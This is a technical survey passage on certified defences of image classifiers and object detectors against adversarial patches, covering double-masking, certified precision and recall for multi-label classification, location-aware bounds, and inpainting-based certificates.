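Lyu and colleagues report that CertMask reaches 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for the 2% patch, against PatchCleanser's 62.1%. They stress that CertMask's computation grows with the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's grows with the square of that number. But CertMask uses 1,176 masks and PatchCleanser uses 36. The paper gives no running times, but at 16.7 milliseconds per prediction CertMask would need about 20 seconds for every image, longer than PatchCleanser's worst case.

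### What CertMask's certificate requires

Lyu and colleagues do not spell out the check behind the 75.5%. Their results fit the condition that the classifier gives the true label under every single mask:

$$F(x \odot m) = y \quad \text{for every mask } m \text{ in the set.}$$

Repeating a grid six times adds no new masked images, so under this condition it should certify the same images as using the grid once. The reported results are consistent with this, as both layouts certify 78.6% of images against a 3% patch.

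This condition is much easier for ambiguous images to meet than two-mask correctness. A photograph of two small dogs and a cat can pass, because no single mask hides both dogs. A picture of one object can also pass if two masks could hide the object but one could not. Minority Reports also needs only single masks, and it certified up to 74.3% with the same transformer and the standard 36 masks. Dropping the second mask could therefore explain about 12 of CertMask's 13.4 extra points. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain partly to avoiding "randomized masking", but PatchCleanser's masks have fixed positions.

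Minority Reports can do without the second mask because it can raise an alarm instead of returning a label. CertMask always returns a label, so correct labels under single masks are not enough. Suppose that two photographs show the house numbers 28 and 71, with the digits far enough apart that no mask touches both. Suppose also that the classifier has learned to return "28" when only the 2 or only the 8 is visible, and "71" when only the 7 or only the 1 is visible. Both photographs then pass every single-mask check. But an attacker can turn either one into 78, so any defence that always returns a label must be wrong for one of them. CertMask gets "28" from the six masks that hide the 7 and "71" from the six that hide the 8, and its rule does not determine which to return. Requiring correct labels under two masks rules out this case.

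The vote can also fail on an ordinary photograph of a dog. When six masks hide the whole patch, the next mask exposes a strip of it at most about 5 pixels wide. If that strip is too thin to fool the classifier, "dog" appears seven times instead of six. The rule then defaults to the majority label, "toaster". The attack succeeds even though every single-mask prediction on the clean photograph was correct.

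So the 75.5% is best read as the share of images that the classifier labels correctly no matter which single mask is applied. That would be useful for a defence with an alarm, but it is not a lower bound on CertMask's accuracy under attack, so it shouldn't be compared directly with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

### Which failures each remedy can reach

Training directly addresses only one of the four reasons a masked image gets the wrong label, the case in which a person would still see the right class.

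| What a person sees in the masked picture | Training on masked pictures | Smaller masks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing identifiable | Helps only if the background gives the object away | Help once two masks no longer hide the object |
| A competing object | Helps only if something visible hints at the hidden object | Help under the same condition |
| The same item as another class | Helps only if something visible reveals the hidden part, such as an off-centre digit | Help once the decisive part is too large to hide |
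| Still the right class | Helps directly | Help, because more of the object stays in view |

The large gains on house numbers suggest that misreadings of this last kind are common in networks without such training. In the first three rows, however, training can succeed only by teaching the classifier to output a label for something that isn't visible in the masked image.

### Naming a dog that is not there

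Random Cutout keeps the label "dog" even when a square covers the whole dog. For a 50-pixel dog in the middle of the picture, this happens in about nine out of ten training images if the squares must lie inside the picture, and in about a quarter if they may run over the edge. Greedy Cutout probably tends to select masks that cover the whole dog, because doing so is a good way to raise the loss. With either method, the network learns to predict "dog" from a meadow, a lead or a blank square, and it may then do the same when there is no dog.

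PatchCleanser's proof uses only the fact that some mask hides everything the attacker changed. Its guarantee for certified images therefore also covers changes larger than the patch, provided they fit under one mask. Suppose training had made the dog-and-cat photograph certifiable as "dog", and one mask covers the dog. If the dog is replaced with grass, the new picture differs from the old one only under that mask, so double-masking must still return "dog" for a photograph that shows only a cat.

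Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this kind of error, which they call excessive invariance. An ordinary adversarial attack changes the classifier's label while people still see the same thing. Theirs does the reverse. If $O(x)$ is the label that people give to an image, the attacker looks for a nearby image $x^*$ with

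$$F(x^*) = F(x) \quad \text{but} \quad O(x^*) \neq O(x).$$

The new image must still show something people can label. The definition narrows an earlier one in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), which allowed changes of any size.

They tested it on MNIST's handwritten digits. For each digit, they found a similar image of a different digit and copied over just enough of the difference to change what people see. Changing about 25 of the 784 pixels gave 55 of 100 images a new label that at least 70% of the human judges agreed on. On the images whose meaning had changed, an undefended network agreed with the judges 80% of the time. The three networks most robust to this type of change agreed only 27% to 47% of the time.

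They also attacked a network with a certificate, a proof that it is at least 87% accurate on the test set when an attacker changes the brightness of every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 images changed within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was still correct, because it covers only whether the network gives the original label, even when the change has made that label wrong.

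Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem in any set of photographs with small objects, because a small change can cover the object. They could not demonstrate it on ImageNet because no network at the time was robust enough. PatchCleanser is robust enough on the images it certifies, at least to changes that fit under one mask.

The usual reply is that masks rarely hide the whole object. When they hide a dog's legs, a classifier that still returns "dog" is using the head and body, as it should. Saha and colleagues also distinguish partial from total occlusion. The reply is convincing for large objects, and some of Xiang and colleagues' results support it. The vision transformer certified 59.4% of ImageNet images before any training with masks, so most of its certificates don't depend on Random Cutout. It also certified fewer images with small objects, whereas a network that often guessed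 hidden objects from the background would have done nearly as well on those as on images with large objects.

However, ordinary training also teaches a network to use backgrounds, and the reply does not cover a small object that one mask can hide, such as the puck among the hockey players. If that photograph is certified as "puck", the defended classifier must still return "puck" after someone removes the puck and fills in the ice. Certified accuracy counts the original photograph as a success because the test set does not include the edited one.

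## Certifying each label separately

A multi-label classifier returns "present" or "absent" for every class on its list instead of picking one label for the whole photograph. For the photograph of the small dog and the large cat, the correct output is "present" for both animals and "absent" for everything else. A defender can certify each class separately. This removes the contradiction between the labelled object and a competing one, but it does not help the classifier detect a dog hidden by a mask.

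### One yes-or-no question per class

If the list has $c$ classes, the true label of an image is a string $y$ of $c$ zeros and ones, where $y[i] = 1$ means that class $i$ is present. MS-COCO, a standard set of photographs of everyday scenes, has 80 classes and therefore $2^{80}$ possible strings. The classifier decides each entry of the string by computing a score between 0 and 1 for that class and returning "present" if the score is above a threshold, such as 0.8. One can therefore treat it as 80 separate classifiers with two possible outputs each, where $F(x)[i]$ is the output for class $i$.

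A single-label classifier outputs the class with the highest score, so a mask over the dog's head can change the label from "dog" to "cat" just by lowering the dog's score below the cat's. A multi-label classifier with a threshold marks "dog" as present whenever the dog's score is above the threshold, whatever the cat's score is. In the photograph of a large dog and a large cat side by side, two masks can hide at most half of either animal. If half of each animal is enough to keep its score above the threshold of 0.8, both classes are "present" under every pair of masks. Both labels can then be certified, even though a single-label classifier could easily have failed certification on this photograph.

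The classes are not completely independent, because one network computes all the scores. If few training photographs of cats also contained dogs, the network might give "dog" a lower score whenever a cat is in view. This could prevent some labels from being certified, but it could not make a certificate invalid, since the check uses the network's actual outputs.

Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, in *WIP* (2024), a workshop paper on work in progress, built a defence on this idea and called it Multi-Label PatchCleanser. It runs double-masking once for every class, with "present" and "absent" as the only labels. The condition for a certificate is two-mask correctness for that class alone:

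$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1)[i] = y[i] \quad \text{for every pair of masks } m_0, m_1 \text{ in the set.}$$

If this holds for class $i$, the single-label proof applies unchanged, so no allowed patch can change the defended output for that class. A failure for "dog" doesn't affect the certificate for "cat".

Classes that do not appear in the photograph need certificates too. If the photograph has no toaster, for example, the classifier must return "absent" for "toaster" under every pair of masks, because otherwise a patch might add that label to the output.

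### Certified precision and recall

PatchDEMUX, which Jacob and colleagues published in 2025, extends the method to any certified single-label defence. Some of those defences only work with a special kind of network, and for these the defender trains a separate two-output network for each class. The experiments use double-masking, which works with any network.

To label an image, PatchDEMUX runs the single-label defence on each class and collects the outputs into one string. To certify a labelled test image, it runs the single-label certification on each class with the true value $y[i]$, and then counts three kinds of class:

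- $TP_{\text{lower}}$ is the number of classes that are present and have a certificate. The defended classifier finds all of these whatever the patch shows, so this is a lower bound on true positives.
- $FN_{\text{upper}}$ is the number of classes that are present and have no certificate. In the worst case the classifier misses them all, so this is an upper bound on false negatives.
- $FP_{\text{upper}}$ is the number of classes that are absent and have no certificate. In the worst case the classifier returns "present" for them all, so this is an upper bound on false positives.

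Precision is the share of the returned labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the classes in the image that the classifier finds. Putting the worst-case counts into the usual formulas gives

$$\text{certified precision} = \frac{TP_{\text{lower}}}{TP_{\text{lower}} + FP_{\text{upper}}}, \qquad \text{certified recall} = \frac{TP_{\text{lower}}}{TP_{\text{lower}} + FN_{\text{upper}}}.$$

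Precision and recall computed this way are both lower bounds under attack. Precision rises with the number of true positives and falls with the number of false positives, and a patch cannot push the first below its bound or the second above its bound. Recall divides the true positives by the number of classes in the image, which no patch changes. For a whole test set, Jacob and colleagues add up the counts over all images before dividing, so a photograph with ten labelled classes influences recall more than a photograph with one.

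The bounds treat every uncertified class as lost although, as with single labels, some of those classes may be safe.

The workshop version used a ResNet on the MS-COCO validation images, with the usual 36 masks and a patch covering about 2% of the pixels. The results below are for a threshold of 0.8. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Setting | Precision | Recall | False labels for every 100 true ones in the images |
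|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 88.07% | 79.23% | 11 |
| Defended, no attack | 92.67% | 61.75% | 5 |
| Defended, any allowed patch | at least 47.36% | at least 38.55% | at most 43 |

The defended classifier is guaranteed to find 38.55% of the labels, wherever the attacker puts the patch in each photograph. Many false labels are possible because most of the 80 classes are absent from any given photograph, and each absent class loses its certificate if its score exceeds the threshold in even one of the 666 masked versions.

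### The small dog and the large cat

The photograph with the 50-pixel dog and the 150-pixel cat had no certificate under a single label, because one mask hides the whole dog and leaves the cat. Suppose a multi-label classifier returns "present" for the dog whenever at least half of it is visible, "present" for the cat in every masked version, since two masks hide at most 36% of it, and never "present" for any other class.

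| Class | True value | Output on the 666 masked versions | Effect on the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Present | "Present" on all | Adds 1 to $TP_{\text{lower}}$ |
| Dog | Present | "Absent" on at least the 36 that include the dog mask | Adds 1 to $FN_{\text{upper}}$ |
| Toaster, and each other class | Absent | "Absent" on all | None |

The certified precision is 1/(1 + 0), or 100%, and the certified recall is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The cat's presence and the absence of every other class are certified, but the dog's presence still isn't.

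The certified absences rule out the "toaster" attack from the single-label case. That attack worked because double-masking rejected the corner mask over the patch when the label under that mask changed from "dog" to "cat".

When each label is certified separately, the change from "dog" to "cat" no longer affects the result for "toaster". The classifier outputs "absent" for "toaster" under the corner mask and under every pair of masks that includes it. The second round is therefore unanimous, and double-masking returns "absent". The attacker can still affect the output for "dog", but cannot remove "cat" or add any other label.

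### Why the defended classifier misses small objects without an attack

Double-masking gives the wrong output for the dog even on the clean photograph. When the first mask covers the dog, the classifier outputs "absent". The dog stays hidden whichever second mask the procedure adds, so every second-round output is also "absent", and the procedure returns that label.

This is worse than the single-label version in one respect. There, a second mask could save the correct label by changing the prediction from "tabby" to "Egyptian cat". With only two outputs, both predictions count as "absent" for the dog, so that change no longer helps. Double-masking therefore drops any object that a single mask can hide, unless the classifier can still tell from the surroundings that the object is there.

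False labels can disappear in the same way. If the undefended classifier mistakes a small metal box for a toaster, masking the box changes the output to "absent", and the output stays "absent" under every second mask.

This fits the workshop results without an attack, where the defence raised precision but lowered recall. Jacob and colleagues hypothesise much the same thing, that undefended classifiers may confuse small objects with each other, while masks may hide these objects and cause misses. They say this needs more testing. One test would be whether the missing labels mostly belong to objects that fit under one mask.

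### Counting what one patch can reach

The basic bounds assume that the attacker can spoil every uncertified class at once. A single patch may not be able to do this, because different classes may be vulnerable at different patch locations. Location-aware certification uses this fact to get tighter bounds.

Jacob and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a dog, a bicycle and people. All three classes fail certification, so the basic certified recall is 0. However, a patch could make the classifier miss the dog and the bicycle only near the bottom left corner, and the people only near the top. Accounting for these locations raises the certified recall to 1/3, because the classifier misses at most two of the three classes wherever the attacker puts the patch.

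To calculate this, let $v_i(r) = 1$ if there is no proof that class $i$ is safe from a patch at position $r$, and 0 if there is. Adding these values over the uncertified classes in the image gives the number that a patch at $r$ might remove, and the attacker's best position gives the new bound:

$$FN_{\text{new}} = \max_r \sum_i v_i(r), \qquad TP_{\text{new}} = TP_{\text{lower}} + FN_{\text{upper}} - FN_{\text{new}}.$$

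With double-masking, the defender can count over 36 masks instead of thousands of patch positions. The proof for a patch under mask $m^*$ uses only pairs of masks that include $m^*$. If the classifier gives the right output for class $i$ under all those pairs, the class is safe from every patch that $m^*$ covers, even if some other pair fails. So when a pair fails, the defender marks both masks in it as vulnerable for that class.

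For example, suppose masks A and B together hide the dog, A and C together hide the bicycle, D and E together hide the people, and no other pair causes a failure.

| Mask covering the patch | Dog | Bicycle | People | Classes at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest total is 2, so $FN_{\text{new}} = 2$, $TP_{\text{new}} = 0 + 3 - 2 = 1$ and the certified recall is 1/3. The result depends on how the vulnerable positions overlap. In the workshop paper's photograph of a dog, a person and a bicycle, no mask puts more than one class at risk, so the certified recall would be 2/3.

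The guarantee covers how many classes the classifier finds, but not which ones. A patch under A might remove the dog and the bicycle, and a patch under D might remove the people. Jacob and colleagues point out that the method therefore cannot give a separate figure for each class.

The argument also holds only for a single patch. With two, an attacker could put one under A and the other under D, and all three classes could disappear. The basic bounds extend to several patches if the single-label defence they are built on does.

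Location-aware certification cannot help certify an object that a single mask can hide. In the photograph of the small dog and the large cat, the mask that hides the dog fails in combination with every other mask, so all 36 masks count as vulnerable. The failure is real, because the defended classifier misses the dog even when the patch changes nothing. The method can help only with objects that take two masks to hide, and only when an image has at least two uncertified classes that are vulnerable in different places.

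A patch that adds false labels must also be in one location, so the same count gives a tighter bound on false positives. Jacob and colleagues find the worst location for misses and the worst location for false labels separately, then assume that the attacker achieves both. A single patch may not be able to do this, so their location-aware figures are still conservative.

### Results on MS-COCO and PASCAL VOC

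Jacob and colleagues tested PatchDEMUX on about 41,000 photographs from MS-COCO and about 5,000 from PASCAL VOC, an older set with 20 classes. They used a vision transformer, 36 masks and a 2% patch.

Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, so the evaluation uses many thresholds instead of one. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall, scaled so that a perfect classifier scores 100%. Certified average precision is computed the same way from certified precision and certified recall.

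| Average precision | MS-COCO | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 91.146% | 96.140% |
| PatchDEMUX, no attack | 85.276% | 92.593% |
| Certified, basic bounds | 41.763% | 54.904% |
| Certified, location-aware | 44.902% | 56.030% |

These percentages are not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1% on ImageNet, which is the share of whole images with a proof. Jacob and colleagues also leave out the part of the curve below 25% recall, because the curves would otherwise begin at different points. Certified precision on MS-COCO is still above 95% at 25% recall. If it is at least as high below that point, including the missing part would raise 44.9% to about 58%.

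The points along the MS-COCO curve show where the guarantee weakens:

| Recall | Precision, no defence | Precision, PatchDEMUX without attack | Certified precision, location-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| 75% | 96.1% | 87.8% | 26.4% |

The method can guarantee a quarter of the labels with very few false ones. Guaranteeing three quarters requires a threshold so low that nearly three false labels are possible for every guaranteed true one. The loss in performance without an attack also appears mainly at high recall, where the classifier has to find the harder objects. Jacob and colleagues suggest that certified results fall off because masks hide objects and because many MS-COCO objects are small compared with the image.

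Results also vary widely between classes. In the workshop paper, the area under the certified curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.858 for "person" and 0.013 for "toaster". The undefended areas were 0.961 and 0.333, so toasters were already hard to recognise without masks, and nearly all of the remaining performance was lost under certification. This may be because people are often large or appear in groups, so two masks cannot hide them all, while a toaster is usually a single small object. The paper doesn't report object sizes, so this is a guess.

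Certification seems to work better for frequent classes. When Jacob and colleagues gave every class equal weight, certified precision at the 0.8 threshold fell from 47.36% to 39.39%, and certified recall from 38.55% to 33.74%. A camera meant to find a rare class could therefore have a much weaker guarantee than the overall figures.

Location-awareness added 3.1 points on MS-COCO and 1.1 on PASCAL VOC. Jacob and colleagues conclude that location-awareness is most useful when the basic bounds are weak. The gain may also be smaller on PASCAL VOC because it has only 20 classes, which leaves fewer chances for two classes to fail in different parts of the same photograph.

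### The effect of training, patch size and the number of masks

Training on masked images with Cutout helps here too. Jacob and colleagues compared four versions of the vision transformer on MS-COCO:

| Training | Average precision, defended, no attack | Certified, basic bounds | Certified, location-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without masks | 83.776% | 35.003% | 38.001% |
| Random Cutout | 85.028% | 40.975% | 43.908% |
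| Greedy Cutout with 36 masks | 85.276% | 41.763% | 44.902% |
| Greedy Cutout with 9 masks | 85.271% | 42.077% | 45.122% |

The main results use the version with 36 masks because it did best without an attack, though the version with nine masks has slightly better certificates. Cutout raised certified average precision by about 7 points with both versions. It also improved the defended classifier by 1.5 points on clean images, whereas in the single-label ImageNet test, Greedy Cutout had lower clean accuracy than Random Cutout.

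The improvement on clean images makes sense given how double-masking drops objects: if training keeps a partly hidden dog's score above the threshold, the mask over the dog no longer produces a consistent "absent" prediction. But some of the gain may come from the model predicting labels for completely hidden objects, which Cutout also encourages. This could happen often in MS-COCO, where many objects are small, and the results do not separate this effect from better recognition of partly hidden objects.

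The PASCAL VOC network was trained without Cutout, so it is fairer to compare its 56.0% with the 38.0% that the MS-COCO network reached without Cutout, a difference of 18 points instead of 11. Jacob and colleagues attribute the better results on PASCAL VOC to its shorter list of classes.

The patch size matters more than the training. These figures are for MS-COCO without Cutout:

| Patch, as a share of the image | Average precision, defended, no attack | Certified, location-aware |
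|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 85.7% | 51.2% |
| 2% | 83.8% | 38.0% |
| 8% | 80.1% | 19.7% |
| 32% | 70.0% | 6.2% |

A larger patch needs larger masks, which hide more of the objects. Even against the smallest patch, certified average precision is 34 points below the result without an attack. With six masks per axis, each mask for this patch covers about 5% of the image, ten times the patch's area, so it can hide many objects that the patch cannot.

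The time per image is easier to reduce. On a typical MS-COCO photograph, the undefended transformer took 31 milliseconds, double-masking for one class took 1.5 seconds, and PatchDEMUX took 5.7 seconds for all 80 classes. PatchDEMUX took less than four times as long as double-masking for one class because each run of the network on a masked image gives the scores for every class, and PatchDEMUX saves them. The additional time comes mostly from the second round of masking, which a photograph needs if masks change the output for any of the 80 classes. That is much more likely than a change for one particular class. The extra 4.2 seconds are enough to run the second round about three times, with 36 masks each time.

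Using 16 masks instead of 36 cut the time for all classes from 5.7 to 1.9 seconds and lowered location-aware average precision without Cutout only from 38.0% to 36.0%. Using four masks cut the time to 0.3 seconds but lowered average precision to 17.7%. Sixteen masks look like a good compromise for processing many images.

### When a mask adds a false label

Certifying each class separately helps with competing objects because a dog and a cat can both be in the photograph. It does not help in the same way when a mask changes the meaning of a single object. If a mask hides the first digit of a 120 speed-limit sign, the classifier may return "absent" for "120" and "present" for "20". Both outputs are wrong, so neither class can be certified.

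For a photograph that shows only this sign, $TP_{\text{lower}} = 0$, $FN_{\text{upper}} = 1$ and $FP_{\text{upper}} = 1$, so certified precision and recall are both 0. The mask here removes the correct label and also adds a false one, whereas in the photograph of the dog and the cat a mask could only remove a correct label.

Double-masking can remove the correct label even from a clean sign. When the first mask hides the first digit of "120", the classifier outputs "absent" for the label "120" under every second mask, so the procedure returns "absent" for that label. It returns "present" for the label "20" only if the classifier outputs "present" under every second mask. If a second mask can hide another digit, the classifier probably will not do so, and the defended classifier then reports no speed limit. In that case, the single-label version would have returned the majority label, "120".

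Treating each speed limit as a separate class ignores the fact that a sign has only one. A defender could enforce this by allowing only one speed per sign, but whether one speed is chosen would then depend on the others again, and the certificates for the separate classes would not automatically cover the final choice. Certifying each label separately therefore suits classes that can appear together better than classes that exclude each other.

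The combination lock that looks like a padlock under a mask falls between these cases. If the multi-label test set accepts both "padlock" and "combination lock" for the clean photograph, "padlock" can still be certified, and the mask prevents certification only for "combination lock".

### Finding objects instead of listing classes

Object detectors can keep the small dog in cases where PatchDEMUX loses it. *DetectorGuard* (2021), the first certified defence for detectors against patches that hide objects, uses a certified image classifier to check for objects that the detector has missed. Its guarantee covered only about 30% of the objects in PASCAL VOC and 10% of those in MS-COCO, even against a 1% patch that had to stay far from the object. *ObjectSeeker* reports certifying two to six times as many objects, with about a 1% loss in performance on clean images.

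Unlike double-masking, ObjectSeeker combines the images by keeping the boxes that the detector finds in the unmasked image and adding any that it finds only in masked ones. One masked image in which the dog is visible can therefore be enough to keep the dog in the output.

The attacker might try to interfere when ObjectSeeker removes duplicates. It discards a box $b_m$ from a masked picture if more than a share $\tau$ of that box lies inside a box of the same class from the unmasked picture, which the attacker may control. But the box from the unmasked picture must then cover part of the real object too. At most the part of $b_m$ outside the true box $b$ can be wasted, so the share of the object that remains covered is more than

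$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b|}{|b|},$$

where $|\cdot|$ is the area. The object has a certificate if, for every allowed patch position, a mask that hides the patch gives a box for which this exceeds a chosen minimum. The guarantee is only that some box with the right class covers that share of the object, and the box may be too large or badly placed.

A 50-pixel dog can have such a certificate against patches in the other half of the picture, since ObjectSeeker can hide that half and leave the dog in view. With PatchDEMUX, the same dog is vulnerable to a patch anywhere in the picture. The tradeoff is that ObjectSeeker has no guarantee against false detections, so an attacker whose patch looks like a toaster can add a toaster to the list of detected objects.

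A multi-label classifier could use the same rule and return "present" if any masked picture gives that output. It would keep the dog on the clean photograph but also accept the toaster, because most masks leave the patch visible. Which errors matter more depends on the use. A car that brakes for an imaginary pedestrian may be safer than one that misses a real pedestrian, but a shop's customers would object to being charged for products that aren't there. Neither rule helps if the patch hides the whole dog, and ObjectSeeker excludes such patches from its threat model.

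### Other attacks and open lists of classes

*MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) is an earlier certified defence for multi-label classifiers against a different attack, in which the attacker may change every pixel but must keep the total change small. The total change is measured by the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under this limit, MultiGuard guarantees that the output includes a certain number of the true labels.

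The L2 norm suits faint noise better than patches. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, changing every value by one brightness step out of 255 gives a norm of about 1.5. A 32-pixel-square patch that turns black pixels white gives a norm of about 55, although it changes only 2% of the image. A guarantee large enough to cover the patch would also have to cover changes to the whole image that could make it unrecognisable.

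Open-vocabulary models are not limited to a fixed list of classes. CLIP, for example, learns from pairs of images and captions, and can compare a photograph with any class name a user types. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview of defences for such models, covers training them on attacked images, adjusting them while they are in use, and methods that need no training. Training on attacked images may not work against all types of attack, according to the overview. There does not yet seem to be a published patch certificate for open-vocabulary models.

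The check for separate classes would carry over in principle. The defender would choose a list of names and a similarity threshold for each, and could then run double-masking on the yes-or-no output for each name. Broader names could keep certificates that narrower ones lose. If a mask hides the small dog, the cat is still visible, so "animal" can remain "present" under every pair of masks even though "dog" does not. But the certificate would cover only the names the defender had checked, and a user could type in another one at any time.

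## Using context to interpret masked regions

When a mask covers the first digit of a 120 speed-limit sign, the defender can still learn about that digit in two ways. The visible part of the image may show that a digit is hidden, for instance because the remaining 20 sits too far to the right. The defender also has the original photograph and could check the pixels under the mask to find out why the label changed.

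The first idea, called inpainting, is to fill a masked region with content predicted from the visible pixels. Zhou and colleagues suggested the second for future defences. Lyu and colleagues suggest neither in the CertMask paper, where they list video and patches of unknown size as future work.

Inpainting is easier to fit into a proof. If a mask covers the whole patch, the attacker can have changed only the pixels under the mask.

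### When filling in a mask keeps the certificate valid

Let $m$ be 0 under the mask and 1 elsewhere, and let $g(x, m)$ be the picture after inpainting. The certificate survives if two images that match outside the mask always produce the same filled picture:

$$x \odot m = x' \odot m \quad \Rightarrow \quad g(x, m) = g(x', m).$$

Under the visible-pixels condition, the inpainting model may use or even repaint anything outside the mask, but nothing under the mask may affect the result.

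Suppose $x'$ is an attacked version of $x$ and the mask $m^*$ hides the whole patch. The two images match outside $m^*$, so the condition gives

$$F(g(x', m^*)) = F(g(x, m^*)).$$

Any prediction made with $m^*$ in place is therefore still a prediction about the clean image. The proof for double-masking needs this fact and two others: the order of the masks makes no difference, and applying a mask twice has the same effect as applying it once. All three hold if the defender applies both masks first and then fills the picture once. An image then has a certificate if

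$$F(g(x, m_0 \odot m_1)) = y \quad \text{for every pair of masks } m_0, m_1 \text{ in the set.}$$

Inpainting the image after the first mask and again after the second would break the proof. Suppose the patch shows the left half of a toaster, and the first mask covers the area to its right. The inpainting model uses the visible half to paint the other half under the mask. The second mask then hides the patch, but the painted half may still be in view, and the classifier may return "toaster" again. In that case, the check would confirm the first mask when it should have rejected it.

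The covered pixels can also leak into the result in less obvious ways. Some image generators work on a compressed version of the image, so the defender must mask the image before compressing it. A caption that guides the inpainting must not come from the unmasked image. The model must not match the filled region's colours to the unmasked image's average colour, because the patch contributes to that average.

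A model that fills masked regions starting from random noise might turn the same masked picture into a 7 one time and a 1 the next, so a check on one set of fills would prove nothing about another. The simplest solution is to fix the noise in advance for each combination of masks. The attacker may know the noise, since the proof doesn't rely on secrecy. But the defender must not derive it from the whole photograph, for example from a checksum of the file, because the patch would then change the noise.

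With fresh noise for each photograph, the guarantee becomes a probability. Double-masking returns the true label if the classifier is right on all 36 filled pictures that include $m^*$ and the procedure reuses each fill within a run. If the classifier is wrong on each of these pictures at most 0.1% of the time, the chance of a wrong answer is at most 3.6%. But to establish that error rate for one picture with 95% confidence, the defender needs about 3,000 fills without an error, or about two million fills per photograph for all 666 pictures.

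### Demasked Smoothing

The closest certified precedent is Demasked Smoothing, which Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues describe in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*. Segmentation needs inpainting more than image classification does, because the network has to label every pixel, including the masked ones.

The defence masks parts of the image, fills them in with an existing inpainting model called ZITS, and runs an ordinary segmentation network on the result. Neither model needs extra training. The defence has two versions, one that raises alarms and one that uses voting.

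In the alarm version, each mask covers one vertical strip, and the strips form a covering mask set. The defence returns the segmentation of the unmasked photograph and raises an alarm for any pixel whose label changes in a filled picture. If it raises no alarm for a pixel in either the clean or the attacked photograph, the patch has not changed that pixel's label. This is because the label in each photograph matches the one from the filled picture whose mask hides the patch, and by the visible-pixels condition that picture is the same for both.

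The voting version hides much more of the photograph. It divides the photograph into columns as wide as the patch and uses five masks, each of which leaves every fifth column visible. From that 20%, the inpainting model has to reconstruct the other 80% or so. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two of the five filled pictures. If all five gave a pixel the same label on the clean photograph, at least three still do after an attack, and the majority vote is unchanged. More generally, if a patch can affect up to $T$ pictures, the defence needs at least $2T + 1$ masks.

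Yatsura and colleagues tested both versions on ADE20K, a set of scenes with 150 classes. These are the results with a transformer called BEiT-B:

| | Alarm version, 1% patch | Voting version, 0.5% patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels with a certified and correct label | 63.55% | 46.22% |
| Certified recall, average over large classes | 57.33% | 41.26% |
| Certified recall, average over all classes | 32.55% | 12.98% |
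| Clean segmentation score (53.08 with no defence) | 53.08 | 24.92 |

The score in the last row measures how well the predicted and true areas of each class overlap, with 100 for a perfect match. The voting version lowers this score by more than half. The alarm version does not lower it, but raises false alarms on 20% of the pixels that the network labels correctly in clean photographs.

Large classes, such as sky and buildings, are those that fill on average more than a fifth of the images in which they appear. They do much better than the rest, as expected, because an inpainting model can continue a wall or a lawn across a gap but has no basis for filling in a particular small object hidden by the mask.

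To measure what inpainting contributes, Yatsura and colleagues repeated the test on 200 photographs with the masked regions left black. With another transformer, the certified share fell from 62.9% to 21.2% in the alarm version and from 47.1% to 18.6% in the voting version. The quality of the inpainting model also mattered, as an older one called GIN reached only 32.1% in the voting version.

Inpainting would probably produce smaller gains in image classification than in segmentation. A segmentation network has to label a black strip and treats it as an object in the scene, whereas an image classifier can ignore it. Xiang and colleagues already certified most ImageNet images using a vision transformer with blank masks and no special training, so inpainting has less room to improve the results.

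Another experiment shows that the share of pixels with a certified and correct label can mislead. The network received one narrow column of the photograph at a time, with everything else black, and usually labelled the black area "wall". The vote was therefore "wall" for most pixels, whatever the photograph showed. Because walls are common in ADE20K, 28.0% of the pixels still got a certified and correct label, but the average recall over all classes was about 1%.

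The alarm version took about two hours on five graphics cards to certify the 2,000 validation photographs, or 18 seconds of graphics-card time per photograph. The voting version took about 11 seconds per photograph.

### Masked autoencoders and diffusion models

Two newer kinds of model, masked autoencoders and diffusion models, could fill in the masked regions. A masked autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct a picture from a small share of its tiles. Zhou and colleagues use the weights of one to start training the transformer that classifies images in MRCert, but their defence doesn't fill in masked regions. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in many small steps.

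A masked autoencoder easily meets the visible-pixels condition, since the hidden tiles can be left out of its input, and it normally gives the same reconstruction every time. However, it is usually trained to minimize the average error per pixel, so it tends to blend the possible answers. If a hidden region could contain either the bar of a 7 or nothing, it may produce a faint grey bar. A diffusion model is more likely to produce a sharp 7 or a sharp 1, but it is slow. With 50 steps per fill, the first round of double-masking would take 1,800 runs of the diffusion model, and checking a certificate would take 33,300.

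Whether such a defence has a certificate depends on where the masks go. A defence that searches for the patch and repaints only the suspicious region has no guarantee unless it can prove that the search never misses, because any part of the patch left outside that region can influence the new content. The patch can also influence the new content if the model repaints the whole picture with the patch in view. Without a proof, researchers can only test these defences against known attacks. To get a certificate from the argument above, a defence has to fill every mask in a covering set and combine the resulting predictions using a rule proven to be sound.

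### Inpainting on three difficult images

An inpainting model and the classifier that receives its output together form a classifier of masked pictures. Inpainting therefore adds no information about the photograph beyond what is visible. The model does bring general knowledge of what scenes look like, and inpainting can help an existing classifier make better use of the visible pixels.

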